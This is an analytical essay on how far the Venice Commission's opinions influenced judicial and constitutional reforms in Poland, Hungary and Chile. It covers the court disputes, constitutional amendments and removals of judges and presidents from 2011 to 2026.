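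The 2020 request was possible because, as Cameron explains, any state institution, not just the government, can ask the Commission for advice within its own field. PiS had recently lost control of the Senate, and its speaker used the procedure against the party's bill. The Senate could delay the bill but lacked the votes to stop it. Cameron suggests that a critical report can strengthen the opposition's voice even under a stable majority government. In this case, the report gave the opposition a stronger argument, but the law still passed.

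### The route through Brussels

PiS could ignore the Venice Commission with few direct consequences, but the European Union had courts and money, and its executive, the European Commission, used the opinions. The European Commission opened a formal dialogue with Poland in January 2016, before the first opinion came out. In July it recommended that Poland take the March opinion fully into account in any reform of the Tribunal. On 20 December 2017, less than two weeks after the opinion on the courts, it began the procedure under Article 7 of the EU treaty, which can end with a state losing its voting rights. The other governments held hearings but never voted. The European Commission withdrew the case in May 2024, after Tusk had taken office (Biagi, *Constitutional Repair in Poland*).

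*Supranational Tug of War* (Hanelt 2024) uses documents and interviews to trace these proceedings up to the end of 2021. Hanelt argues that the EU must do three things before it can penalize a backsliding government: judge the threat correctly, find a suitable legal tool and build political support for using it. An expert opinion helps most with the first. Officials in Brussels can learn from it what a technical change to a quorum will do to a court, and they cannot easily be accused of steering the body that wrote it. It has much less effect on whether other governments will vote for sanctions. Hanelt found that no EU action visibly contained the Polish government's efforts to capture the judiciary.

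PiS partly retreated twice, and these cases show what influenced it. In 2018 it lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them. The Venice Commission had advised against this in December 2017, but PiS did not change course over the next ten months. On 19 October 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the measure, and on 21 November the Sejm voted to reverse it. This timing suggests that the opinion had little separate effect. It may have helped the European Commission prepare the case, but the case rested on the EU treaty, and the Court could have heard it without any opinion.

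The second retreat concerned a new disciplinary chamber of the Supreme Court. The Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work in July 2021, and in October began fining the country €1 million a day for disobeying. Parliament abolished the chamber in June 2022. That same month, EU governments approved a recovery plan for Poland that made payment depend on changes to judicial discipline. Review of Democracy's *Repairing the Polish Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) calls the fine a record and lists it with the frozen EU funds among the costs of the crisis. Court judgments with no money at stake often failed too. According to Biagi, PiS carried out none of the main European rulings on the National Council while in power.

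The Court of Justice and the financial pressure therefore deserve most of the credit for these two changes. The opinions probably helped the European Commission make its case earlier and more precisely, but no one has shown that it would have done less without them. In *The Venice Commission's Impact Regarding the Fight with Democratic Backsliding*, an academic article written after he left office, Bodnar (2026) concludes that the opinions affected European Commission policy and strengthened civil society. The record supports the first claim, at least to the extent that officials used the opinions. The second claim is plausible but harder to check.

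EU officials cite the Venice Commission more often than they used to. Verfassungsblog counted more than 160 mentions in the European Commission's July 2025 rule-of-law reports, up from 68 in the first edition in 2020, although the 2025 edition covered more countries.

The largest change came in October 2023, when Poles voted out the government. In February 2024 the EU agreed to release up to €137 billion to Poland based on the new government's plans and first steps, before parliament had repaired either the Tribunal or the National Council.

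### A willing government and an unwilling president

The Tusk government wanted the Commission's advice and mostly shared its aims. But it lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto. Duda remained president until August 2025, when Karol Nawrocki, also aligned with PiS, succeeded him.

The first attempt at repair was a bill to let judges elect the judicial members of the National Council again. The Sejm passed it on 12 April 2024, a Venice Commission delegation visited Warsaw two weeks later, and the Commission issued an urgent opinion on 8 May. It welcomed the return to elections by judges, which it said the European courts already required. It also accepted that the sitting members should lose their posts early, even though it had criticised PiS for removing members early in 2017. It reasoned that security of tenure protects only people whose appointment complied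 with the constitution and European standards. Otherwise a government could break the rules on appointments and then use tenure to make the result permanent.

The Commission objected to one part of the bill, which would have barred judges appointed or promoted through the politicised council from standing in the first election unless they returned to their old posts. This affected between 2,500 and 3,500 people, and the Commission thought a blanket ban without individual assessment was disproportionate. Later in May the Senate amended the bill to let the judges stand, but in July the Sejm restored the ban.

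The Senate's amendment is the best evidence in the Polish record that an opinion changed what legislators did. The Sejm had just voted for the ban, the amendment came within weeks of the advice, and no court or lender was demanding that particular change. Some senators may have had doubts already, so even this effect is uncertain, and it lasted only about two months.

Duda refused to sign the law and sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal, where PiS nominees held every seat. The Tribunal ruled in November 2025, and the law never took effect. Bodnar (2026) writes in *The National Council of the Judiciary in Poland* that his successor as justice minister, the former judge Waldemar Żurek, then prepared a second bill, which parliament passed on 23 January 2026. Żurek presented it as a compromise that took account of some of Duda's concerns. The bill required candidates to have ten years' experience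 as a judge and five years in their current post.

Nawrocki vetoed the bill on 19 February. His office objected that the experience rule arbitrarily excluded many judges and that parliament, which represents all Poles, would lose its role in choosing the council. He also said the law would cast doubt on about 3,000 judges and all their rulings, according to Notes from Poland (2026), an English-language news site. The government replied that the PiS reforms had caused the chaos and that signing the bill would have helped to end it.

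The government had already begun a "plan B" that didn't need the president's signature. The PiS law of 2017 still let the Sejm choose the council's 15 judges, so the majority promised to choose those whom judges themselves had selected. Sixty judges put themselves forward, and about 60 percent of Polish judges took part in the selection in April. The law also entitled each parliamentary group to at least one candidate, and the majority decided to follow that rule. On 15 May the Sejm elected 13 of the judges' choices and two opposition nominees, one of them Łukasz Piebiak, whom Bodnar calls the architect of the PiS judicial reforms. The new council first met on 11 June and passed 143 resolutions on personnel matters in its first 100 days, according to Rzeczpospolita's *143 uchwały w 100 dni* (2026).

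The text of the 2017 law has not changed since the Commission reviewed it, but judges now effectively choose most of the judicial members, as the Commission had advised since 2017. A count of amended laws would miss this change. Still, it is hard to credit the Commission with it, because election by judges was the Polish practice before 2017, the European courts had condemned the alternative, and the coalition had campaigned on restoring judicial independence. In an opinion of 27 February 2026, quoted by Bodnar, the Commission did say that plan B "could represent a step in the right direction", but the speaker of the Sejm had already started the process by then.

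### What to do about the disputed judges

That opinion mainly addressed a harder problem, the status of the judges whom the politicised council had nominated between 2018 and 2025. Wójcik's *Bodnar Asks the Venice Commission to Evaluate Solutions for the Neo-Judge Issue* explained that in July 2024 Bodnar had asked the Commission to assess two models for dealing with some 2,500 of them, one from the judges' association Iustitia and the other from the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights. The Commission answered in October that parliament should not remove such a large group by statute without individual assessment. *Council of Europe commission report is a punch on the nose* (2024), from the conservative outlet Brussels Signal, presented the opinion as a defeat for Bodnar's plans for a "wholesale purge".

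After becoming minister, Żurek withdrew a draft law on these judges from review by the Commission. The Parliamentary Assembly's monitoring committee then requested the opinion itself, so the review went ahead without his consent. The Commission supported the draft's aims and called the scale of the irregularities "unprecedented". It recommended that most of the affected judges stay in their posts until new competitions for them were complete, with possible exceptions for two chambers of the Supreme Court. It also recommended that courts be able to review the competition results, and that anyone who wanted to reopen a case because of an improperly appointed judge should have to show that the judge's involvement had affected the outcome.

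Polskie Radio's *Venice Commission formally adopts opinion on Poland's 'neo-judge' legislation* (2026) reports that Commission members told the Polish Press Agency the plenary debate on 6 March was unusually long. An adviser to President Nawrocki and a deputy justice minister both travelled to Venice for it. Even if the government accepts the recommendations, a statute on these judges would need the signature of Nawrocki, who has already vetoed one bill because it cast doubt on them.

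### The oath dispute of 2026

Reform of the Constitutional Tribunal met the same obstacle. Bodnar's ministry proposed to make appointments less political and to keep recent politicians off the court for a time, and the Commission assessed the package in December 2024. Nawrocki's election the next year closed the normal legislative route, according to Review of Democracy. The government had meanwhile refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice found that the Tribunal was no longer an independent and impartial court established by law. *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (Jaraczewski and Pech, 2026) discusses the judgment.

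The coalition then changed tactics and began to fill vacant seats. In March 2026 the Sejm elected six judges, but Nawrocki would accept the oath of only two, alleging errors in the election of the other four. In April the government arranged for those four to swear their oaths before parliament (Harper, *Poland's parliament plans to swear in judges after president's delay*, 2026). On 12 May the Tribunal, still led by PiS appointees, ruled in the president's favour (Notes from Poland, *Polish constitutional court endorses president’s right not to swear in new judges*, 2026). On 29 June the monitoring committee asked the Venice Commission for its view.

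The Commission adopted its opinion on 9 October. It compared the oath rules of other European countries and found no common model. It noted that in Poland the duty to swear before the president comes from an ordinary statute, not the constitution, and concluded that the president's largely ceremonial role gives him no power to review the Sejm's choice. It said Nawrocki should accept the oaths promptly. If he refused, the judges should be able to take them without him, as long as they used the prescribed words, someone properly verified the act, and the oath was addressed and sent to the president. Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja Wenecka uderza w Nawrockiego. Jednoznaczne stanowisko ws. sędziów TK* (2026) set out this reasoning when the opinion was published on 13 October.

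That same day, the speaker of the Sejm, Włodzimierz Czarzasty, cited the opinion and announced that the judges Nawrocki had turned away would take their oath in another form, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Opinia Komisji Weneckiej* (2026). Nawrocki's spokesman replied that the Commission's opinions do not change Polish law and cannot influence the decisions of parliament or the president. *Komisja Wenecka zabrała głos ws. TK. Ostra reakcja Pałacu Prezydenckiego* (Bugaj, 2026) reports that another of Nawrocki's officials questioned the Commission's membership.

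The opinion did not persuade the president, and the government had already been using the alternative oath for six months when the opinion came out. At most, the opinion sped up the swearing-in of a fifth judge, Maciej Berek, a former minister whom the Sejm had elected in September, and gave the government a better justification for all five oaths.

On 30 October the eight judges elected that year took over the Tribunal and announced that they had suspended its president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy. Riot police kept the two men out of the grounds. Nawrocki forced his way into the building that night and clashed with the new judges. The International Commission of Jurists, a Swiss-based NGO, said that the takeover violated international standards on judicial independence, but also criticised Nawrocki for refusing to accept the judges' oaths (Notes from Poland, *International Commission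 of Jurists criticises takeover of Polish constitutional court*, 2026). The European Commission said that parliament had the right to appoint the judges (Euronews, *EU Commission*, 2026). In November the two camps still disagreed about who lawfully ran the court. Szczerbiak warns of a lasting "legal dualism", in which people's political loyalties determine whether they accept a judge's authority.

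### Is the Commission too formalist?

Some scholars who want the courts repaired think the Commission has made that harder. *The Venice Commission and the Lawmaking Process in Constitutional Reconstruction* (2025), an article in the *Hague Journal on the Rule of Law*, uses Poland to argue that the Commission puts correct procedure ahead of the democratic quality of lawmaking. That approach may suit a healthy democracy, but in a damaged one, where the previous government has written some of the rules to protect its own people, a reformer who follows them all may be unable to change anything.

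A contribution to a Verfassungsblog debate applied this criticism to the opinions of October and December 2024. Its author wrote that the rapporteurs clearly understood how serious the situation was but still insisted that only a process run from within the judiciary could dismiss judges whose appointments were formally legal. In Poland, such a process would need a new statute, which the president could block, and would have to operate in courts where thousands of the disputed judges already sit.

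The case for the Commission's position is that its standards must apply to reformers too. PiS also said it was repairing a flawed judiciary when it cut short the terms of the National Council's members in 2017, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that those members should have been able to challenge their removal in court. If a new majority may dismiss judges in bulk because it believes the previous majority appointed them improperly, the next majority can do the same to the new majority's appointees. Assessing judges individually also protects those who simply applied for a post through the only council that existed.

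The two sides disagree less than the word "formalist" suggests. In May 2024 the Commission accepted the early removal of the council's members because of how they had been chosen, which a strict formalist would not have done. Its 2026 opinion on the oath went further and allowed judges to depart from the usual statutory procedure when the president was using it to block them. Wojciech Sadurski, a legal scholar and member of the Commission, welcomed this as a principled refusal to treat every inherited statute as binding. In *What the Oath-Taking Opinion Really Means* (2026), he calls a country a "Sisyphean democracy" when obeying the old government's rules preserves that government's power after it has lost an election.

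The Commission and its critics still disagree about whether any test can distinguish repairing the judiciary from capturing it, regardless of who is in power. The Commission would consider whether the original appointment was defective and then, for ordinary judges, review each case individually. Its critics can fairly reply that this takes years and needs cooperation that the other side will not give. But what happened to the two council bills counts against the claim that the Commission's caution was the main obstacle to reform. The Commission had approved the central parts of the 2024 bill, and Duda still blocked it. Nawrocki then blocked Żurek's more conciliatory version. A bolder opinion from the Commission would not have removed either president's power to refuse to sign.

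## Did the Venice Commission change what Hungary did?

Polish reformers after 2023 could not get past a president's veto, but Hungarian governments have rarely had that problem. Viktor Orbán's nationalist party, Fidesz, governed from 2010 to 2026 and for most of that time held two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without other parties' votes. Péter Magyar's Tisza party also won a two-thirds majority in April 2026. When the Venice Commission or a court objected to a law, a government with such a majority could reword it slightly or move it into the constitution, where the Constitutional Court could not strike it down.

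The Venice Commission's *Hungary* page lists 29 opinions on the country, and all but one date from Orbán's years in power.

### The new constitution, 2011 to 2013

In early 2011 the government asked the Commission three technical questions about a constitution it was drafting. One was about the use of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the other two were about who could take a law to the Constitutional Court, and when. The Commission answered in March and also gave advice on procedure. It called for "a wide and substantive debate" and warned against rigid deadlines, according to the *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a Budapest rights group. Parliament adopted the constitution, known as the Fundamental Law, three weeks later with only the governing parties' votes.

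The Commission reviewed the finished Fundamental Law in June 2011, this time for the Parliamentary Assembly. One of its main objections was to the number of cardinal laws, which parliament can pass or amend only by a two-thirds majority. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026) counts around 35 areas that the Fundamental Law reserved for them, from family policy to taxation. A later government with an ordinary majority could not have changed Fidesz's policies in those areas. The Commission also objected to a rule that largely stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing tax and budget laws.

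New laws on the courts gave great power to the head of a National Office for the Judiciary, whom parliament elected to a nine-year term. She could influence judges' careers and move cases from one court to another. In March 2012 the Commission called this a threat to judicial independence. Parliament amended the laws in July and gave a council of judges some control over the Office, but in October the Commission found the changes insufficient.

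In March 2013 parliament passed the Fourth Amendment, which wrote into the constitution several rules that the Constitutional Court had struck down. It also repealed the Court's rulings from before 2012. Two days after the vote, the Hungarian government and the Council of Europe's Secretary General requested an opinion from the Commission. The Commission replied in June that the government was using the constitution to shield ordinary laws from review. Parliament responded in September with a Fifth Amendment.

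| Advice from 2011 to 2013 | What parliament did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the head of the judicial office from moving cases between courts | Removed the power in 2013 | Adopted |
| Drop a clause allowing special taxes to pay for court-ordered debts | Repealed it in the Fifth Amendment | Adopted |
| Do not suddenly lower judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 | Set it at 65, phased in over ten years, after two courts had ruled against the law | Partly adopted |
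| Lift the ban on campaign advertising on commercial television | Allowed the advertisements, but only if broadcasters ran them free of charge | Adopted in form |
| Take the recognition of churches out of parliament's hands | Let any group call itself a church, but kept the vote on which ones get full state benefits | Adopted in form |
| Put the head of the judicial office under real supervision | Gave the judges' council some rights of consent, but left the main powers in place | Mostly in form |
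| Let the Constitutional Court review tax and budget laws | Kept the restriction | Refused |
| Cut the number of cardinal laws | Kept them | Refused |
| Do not use the constitution to override the Constitutional Court | Kept most of the Fourth Amendment | Refused |

These nine points are a selection, so they can't be used to calculate how often Hungary followed the Commission's recommendations, but they show how a government can follow a recommendation's wording while avoiding its purpose. After the Fifth Amendment, commercial channels could legally carry party advertisements, but they had no financial reason to, and hardly any did in the 2014 campaign. The government had said the package should satisfy its critics, but Human Rights Watch called it "largely cosmetic", according to EUbusiness' *Hungary criticised for 'cosmetic' constitution changes*.

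The weakness of the judges' council became obvious only when it tried to use its powers. In 2019 it asked parliament to dismiss Tünde Handó, the head of the judicial office, over her handling of court appointments. The council could supervise her, but only the parliamentary majority that had elected her could remove her, and it refused.

The opinion probably did not cause the real concessions either. The Fifth Amendment dealt with the transfer of cases, the special taxes and the advertising ban, but the European Commission had already complained about all three in April 2013, two months before the opinion. Parliament acted on the retirement age only after Hungary's Constitutional Court had annulled the rule and the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against it.

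Some of the advice Hungary had rejected became law after Orbán lost power. In July 2026 the new majority passed an amendment that restored the Constitutional Court's power to review financial legislation and reduced the number of subjects that need cardinal laws. The Commission had objected to the limits on the Court and the wide use of cardinal laws 15 years earlier. But the new government, which wanted to undo Orbán's system, did not follow all of the Commission's advice. The amendment left other provisions from 2013 in place, including the rules on political advertising and parliament's role in recognising churches, although the Hungarian Helsinki Committee had asked for their repeal.

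### Two possible successes

In 2018 the government proposed a package of laws it called "Stop Soros", after George Soros, a financier who funds liberal causes. The package would make it a crime, in some circumstances, to organise help for asylum seekers. The Commission and ODIHR examined the bill together, and the Commission met the foreign minister on 18 June. Parliament passed the bill two days later, just before the Commission's plenary adopted the joint opinion, which recommended repealing the new offence.

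The Commission later linked this opinion to a February 2019 judgment of Hungary's Constitutional Court. The judges upheld the offence but ruled that it could not cover selfless help to people in need. This moved the law towards the Commission's advice, and the opinion may have encouraged the judges to narrow it. However, Amnesty International's Hungarian branch had brought its own challenge, and the Court could base the exception on the Fundamental Law's commitment to helping the vulnerable. At most, the opinion contributed to a narrower reading of a law that the Commission wanted parliament to repeal. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice found that the offence breached EU law.

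The Commission had no visible success with a related measure, a special tax on funding for activities that support immigration. EU Reporter's *Albania, Hungary, Malta and Turkey among key opinions adopted by #VeniceCommission* describes the joint opinion of December 2018, which found that the tax violated freedom of expression. Parliament did not repeal the tax in response.

A better candidate is the law on administrative courts, which hear disputes between citizens and the state. In December 2018 parliament voted to create a separate system of these courts and gave the justice minister wide powers over their judges and budgets. The minister, László Trócsányi, asked the Commission for an opinion. In March 2019 the Commission accepted the idea of separate courts, which many European countries have, but objected to the minister's powers. Parliament made some amendments in April. On 30 May the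 government postponed the system indefinitely, and the courts were never set up.

The opinion probably influenced the April amendments, which dealt with points it had raised. The decision to give up the courts is harder to attribute to the opinion. The European People's Party, the main centre-right group in EU politics, had suspended Fidesz in March, partly over the rule of law, and the European Parliament elections had ended four days before the announcement. Fidesz wanted to keep its allies and secure a good post in the next European Commission. If the opinion alone had been decisive, the government would have had no reason to amend the law before dropping it two months later.

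The government did not give up its influence over administrative cases either. In December 2019 parliament made it easier for Constitutional Court judges to move to the ordinary courts. András Zs. Varga, who had no real experience as an ordinary judge, used this route to become president of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, in 2021. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee calls the legislation "tailor-made" and notes that the judges' council had expressly objected to him. In another opinion in 2021, the Commission criticised the rules behind his appointment, but he kept his post.

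### Money, court rulings and the last opinions under Orbán

Orbán's government gave way more clearly when the EU could penalize it. A 2017 law required civil society groups with foreign funding to register and label themselves as foreign-funded. Parliament softened a few details after a preliminary opinion from the Venice Commission, but kept the register and the label. It repealed the law only in 2021, after the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary.

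The same thing happened with the judges' council. The Venice Commission asked for a stronger council in 2012, and parliament provided one in May 2023, as part of a reform the EU had required before it would release frozen funds. The European Commission unblocked about €10 billion that December. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, welcomed the reform. The Venice Commission's earlier work may have helped EU officials decide what to ask for, but its advice alone had not produced a stronger council in eleven years.

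The government made no similar concessions in response to the opinions of 2024 and 2025. The first concerned a new Sovereignty Protection Office, which could investigate organisations and people suspected of serving foreign interests. The Commission recommended abolishing the office, but it continued to operate. Another opinion reviewed changes that opened the post of prosecutor general to political appointees, as Farkas explains in *Hungary's 14th Constitutional Amendment*. The Commission could review the Fifteenth Amendment, which restricted the rights of LGBT people and some dual citizens, only after parliament had passed it on 14 April 2025. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), parliament passed it without public debate, and the president signed it the same day.

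Hungary did shelve one bill from this period, which would have let the authorities blacklist and cut off funding to organisations they considered a threat to the country's sovereignty. The governing party postponed the vote in June 2025 after large protests. The Venice Commission's experts didn't visit Budapest until September, so their opinion can't have caused the delay. In a submission from Amnesty International Hungary (2026), Hungarian civil society groups reported that by mid-January the authorities had taken no systematic steps on the European Commission's latest recommendations about judicial independence either.

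### The removals of 2026

After the election of 12 April 2026, Magyar called on President Tamás Sulyok to resign, accusing him of failing to defend the constitution against Orbán. Sulyok is a constitutional lawyer who had led the Constitutional Court before the Fidesz majority elected him president in 2024. Hungarian presidents have limited powers, but they can return a law to parliament or send it to the Constitutional Court before signing it. Sulyok refused to resign and, on 29 May, asked the Venice Commission whether parliament could remove him without finding that he had broken the law.

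Sulyok (2026), in *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law*, accepted that parliament could change how presidents are elected, but argued that it could not use such a reform to remove the one in office. Hungary's impeachment procedure requires an intentional breach of the law or an intentional crime. Two thirds of parliament must vote to begin it, and the Constitutional Court then decides. No one had claimed that Sulyok's own election was irregular. If a majority could end a president's term because it found him unworthy, he wrote, any future president would hesitate before sending a law to the Court.

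The government published its draft of the Seventeenth Amendment on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. A Commission delegation visited Budapest on 2 July at Magyar's invitation and met him and Sulyok. Parliament passed the amendment on 13 July. Later that day, the president's office announced that the Commission had moved his request from the urgent to the ordinary procedure and would take it up in October, according to Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026).

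The amendment ended Sulyok's term the day after it came into force. It also restored an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, which removed four of the 15 on 1 September, including the Court's president, Péter Polt. A fifth judge, Csaba Hende, lost his seat because he had been a member of parliament from 2002 to 2025. Kovács (2026) reports in *Polt Péter és három másik alkotmánybíró megbízása is lejárt az Alaptörvény-módosítás miatt* that the amendment bars anyone with 12 years in parliament from standing again and disqualifies them from the Court.

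The government justified moving quickly by arguing that Fidesz had put loyal officials into long terms of office to obstruct its successors, and that voters had given Tisza an exceptional mandate to remove them. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, add that Tisza wanted access to EU funds frozen over the rule of law. The official explanation, quoted in Gondola's *Lejárt négy alkotmánybíró megbízatása kedden* (2026), called the changes urgent because the old constitution could not stay as it was until a new one was ready. It also said that Fidesz had abolished the age limit in 2013 to keep its own nominees on the Court.

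Impeachment would have been slow and might have failed. The Constitutional Court would have had no deadline for deciding the case, and the Fidesz majority had chosen most of its judges. But the need for speed was less obvious than the government suggested. Although Sulyok could delay ordinary laws, a two-thirds majority could amend the constitution if the Court ruled against it. Waiting until October for an opinion would have delayed Tisza's programme but probably not prevented it.

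The government had prominent defenders. In Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), the law professor Nóra Chronowski accepted the removal as an exceptional measure. She pointed out that Sulyok had signed the Fifteenth Amendment without comment, and concluded that he was protecting his own job more than the rule of law. Two months later, parliament elected her to the Constitutional Court, which gave her a direct interest in the outcome. ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reports that Tisza had nominated all five new judges and that each received 137 votes to 6. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, was more worried, calling the removals perilous but necessary.

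Rights groups had spent years criticising Orbán, and most of them agreed with the government's aim but objected to its method, for different reasons. Amnesty International Hungary called Sulyok "unworthy of his office" (Daily Maverick, 2026) but wanted parliament to use impeachment (Logos Press, *Hungary returns to EU rule of law controversy over constitutional reform*). Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised the haste and the lack of due process for the president and the head of the Constitutional Court.

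The Hungarian Helsinki Committee took a position closer to the government's. It relied on the Venice Commission's March 2026 opinion on Poland, which treated security of tenure as a means of protecting the rule of law and accepted that it may give way when the rule of law itself needs repair. The Committee read the opinion as requiring a government in that situation to give clear public reasons, consult widely, avoid disproportionate harm and choose successors through an independent procedure. It thought the removals could be justified in principle. But it considered five days too short for consultation, since Hungarian law requires eight even for ordinary bills, and it objected that the draft explained the president's removal only by a "serious loss of public trust". The Committee argued that a fuller explanation would make it harder for a later majority to cite the case as a precedent for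 its own purges.

The Committee also thought the age limit was the wrong test for the judges, because a judge's age has nothing to do with how the judge was chosen. It would have ended the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had chosen without the opposition, and given the current opposition a real part in electing their replacements. This would have removed more judges, but on a principle the government could defend. After the vote, Fazekas and colleagues, who work for the Committee, wrote that the lack of precedents was a good reason to ask the Venice Commission about the plans. They considered the 12-year limit for members of parliament the most problematic new rule, since it mainly affects the opposition. By Gizińska's count, it will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again.

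Fidesz challenged the amendment before the Constitutional Court, which declined to examine it, mainly because it lacked jurisdiction. The Venice Commission did not deal with the matter in October after all. The opinions it adopted that month were on Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro and Poland (Venice Commission, 2026). A delegation returned to Budapest on 29 October, and Fidesz gave it a written analysis of the amendment, according to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026). The government had meanwhile added its own questions about how to draft the new constitution. Sereg reported on 27 November, in *Nemcsak Sulyok Tamás, hanem a Tisza-kormány kérdéseire is válaszol a Velencei Bizottság* (2026), that the Commission was expected to adopt its opinion at the session of 11 and 12 December. In early December the outcome was still unknown.

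The opinion will come too late to affect the removals, and parliament is unlikely to reverse them now that it has elected new judges. The opinion could still influence the new constitution, which the government expects will take a year or more and plans to put to a referendum. If the Commission recommends giving the opposition a role in choosing judges and Tisza then does so, that would be some evidence of influence, although the Helsinki Committee has already asked for the same thing.

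### Does the Commission apply one standard?

Orbán's government often replied to criticism by attacking the Commission. After an opinion on constitutional changes affecting LGBT people, state secretary Zoltán Kovács said that it "recites the propaganda of the left wing and of George Soros", Hungary Today reported. Fidesz ministers and scholars close to them also argued, more seriously, that "the rule of law" has no agreed definition, that the Commission derives its European standards from widely varying national practices, and that it condemns in Hungary what it tolerates elsewhere. In Germany, for example, politicians take a large part in choosing federal judges.

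One reply is that the standards are more specific than this suggests. In 2016 the Commission published a checklist for assessing the rule of law, and in December 2025 it adopted a revised version, which Biagi describes in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist of the Venice Commission*. A checklist makes it easier to see which test a law has failed, but it doesn't determine how much weight each test should have.

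Comparisons with other countries can also mislead. Letting parliament elect judges may be harmless where parties must agree on the candidates, but dangerous where one party can elect them all and also controls their promotion. The American legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele called Orbán's Hungary a "Frankenstate", assembled from parts that each existed in some respectable democracy. The Commission can answer the charge of double standards by pointing to such differences between countries, but only if it explains each time which missing safeguard makes the difference. When it doesn't, a government has some reason to call the result arbitrary.

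The Commission does not choose which countries to examine, and the Parliamentary Assembly made most of the recent requests about Hungary. That partly answers the complaint about unequal attention, but the Assembly's requests may themselves be politically motivated. The Commission also accepted some of what Fidesz did. In 2011 it agreed that Hungary could abolish a rule that let anyone challenge a law before the Constitutional Court, even though many of the government's critics wanted to keep it.

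Since the change of government, the two camps have partly swapped arguments. Sulyok's submission cites the Commission's opinions on Romania, Montenegro and other countries as firm standards, though his allies had for years called such standards vague. Eörsi (2026), in *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát*, points out that Fidesz ignored the Commission's opinions while in power. The international lawyer Tamás Lattmann suspects that Fidesz now wants to use the procedure as a communications weapon, according to Barta (2026), in *A Velencei Bizottság magyar tagja még az ülésteremben sem lehet ott*. Even if both are right about Fidesz's motives, Sulyok's legal argument could still be correct.

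His case will test the complaint unusually directly, because the Commission has already judged a similar method in Hungary. In 2012 it criticised a new eligibility rule that kept András Baka, the president of Hungary's old Supreme Court, from leading its successor, and said that laws aimed at one person were contrary to the rule of law. Baka, who had publicly opposed the government's court reforms, later won his case at the European Court of Human Rights. Magyar's government, by contrast, accuses Sulyok of staying silent when he should have objected. The Commission will have to decide whether that difference, and the aim of repairing the constitution, can justify ending one man's term through a law that names his office.

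## What happened to the Venice Commission's advice in Latin America?

The clearest concessions in Poland and Hungary came after the EU's Court of Justice had ruled or when money was at stake. Latin American governments are not subject to that court and cannot join the EU, so the region gives some idea of what the Venice Commission's advice achieves by itself. The Venice Commission's *Latin America* page lists Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru as full members. The EU pays for much of the Venice Commission's work in the region, including a 2022 visit to Chile, but this money doesn't reward governments for following the advice.

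There are few cases to study. As of May 2025, the Venice Commission's *Documents by opinions and studies* listed opinions on only six countries in Latin America: Bolivia, Chile, Haiti, Mexico, Peru and Venezuela.

### Chile

After mass protests in 2019, Chile's parties agreed to replace the 1980 constitution, which dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. In May 2021 voters elected a Constitutional Convention to write the new text. The president of the Senate, Ximena Rincón, rather than the Convention, asked the Venice Commission for advice in a letter of 5 January 2022, according to the Venice Commission's *CHILE* (2022). The Senate had a direct interest in the Convention's work. The final draft would have replaced the Senate with a chamber representing the regions, as ConstitutionNet's *Reshaping the Chilean political regime* explains.

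A delegation from the Venice Commission met the Convention's leaders in Santiago, and the Commission adopted its opinion on 18 and 19 March, about two months before the Convention finished its first full draft. The opinion's main advice was to seek the widest possible consensus and to write the constitution in fairly general terms, and the Commission's *Opinión sobre la reforma constitucional de 2023* (2023) later quoted this advice at length. The Commission argued that elected governments should normally be able to decide economic, social and tax policy by simple majority, because otherwise elections lose their meaning. On 29 March a Santiago think tank held a seminar on what the opinion meant for the Convention, so the Convention's members had a good chance of hearing about the opinion.

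The Convention's draft did the opposite. *In Chile, constitutional convention announces full draft of new constitution* (Bartlett, 2022) reported that the draft made higher education free, required gender parity across government and made the state responsible for preventing and adapting to climate change. It had 499 articles. The Convention later cut it to 388, but had always planned a last stage to remove repetition, so the cut is weak evidence that the opinion had an effect. On 4 September 2022, 62 percent of voters rejected the text, on a turnout of almost 86 percent.

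The Commission was advising the drafters of Chile's proposed constitution, so their revisions are a fairer test of whether Chile followed the advice than the referendum result. They apparently did not change the text's level of detail. The referendum result is consistent with the Commission's warning that a constitution needs broad agreement, but it doesn't prove the Commission was right, because many voters also disliked the plan to define Chile as a plurinational state, and the Convention itself had become unpopular.

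The parties organised their next attempt much more in line with the Commission's advice. In December 2022 they agreed on 12 principles that the new text had to respect and divided the work among three bodies. Congress chose 24 experts to write a first draft, voters elected a Constitutional Council to amend it, and 14 lawyers checked the result against the principles. The Venice Commission found that the principles matched its earlier recommendations on constitutional reform. But it also described the new rules as a contrast with the first process or a reaction to it. A heavy defeat at the polls had given the parties reason enough to change their method even without the Commission's opinion.

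Juan Antonio Coloma, by then president of the Senate, requested a second opinion in letters sent between 9 August and 26 September 2023. The Commission adopted the opinion on 6 and 7 October, a few days after the Council had finished its version. The experts could still propose improvements and the Council could still accept them, but the Commission said it had so little time that it would address only the main and most controversial questions.

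Some of the Commission's answers required no action. When senators asked whether a democratic state must give international treaties a particular rank in its legal system, the Commission replied that states may choose. It accepted both the experts' clause and the Council's, which put more weight on the supremacy of the constitution, so neither side had to change anything.

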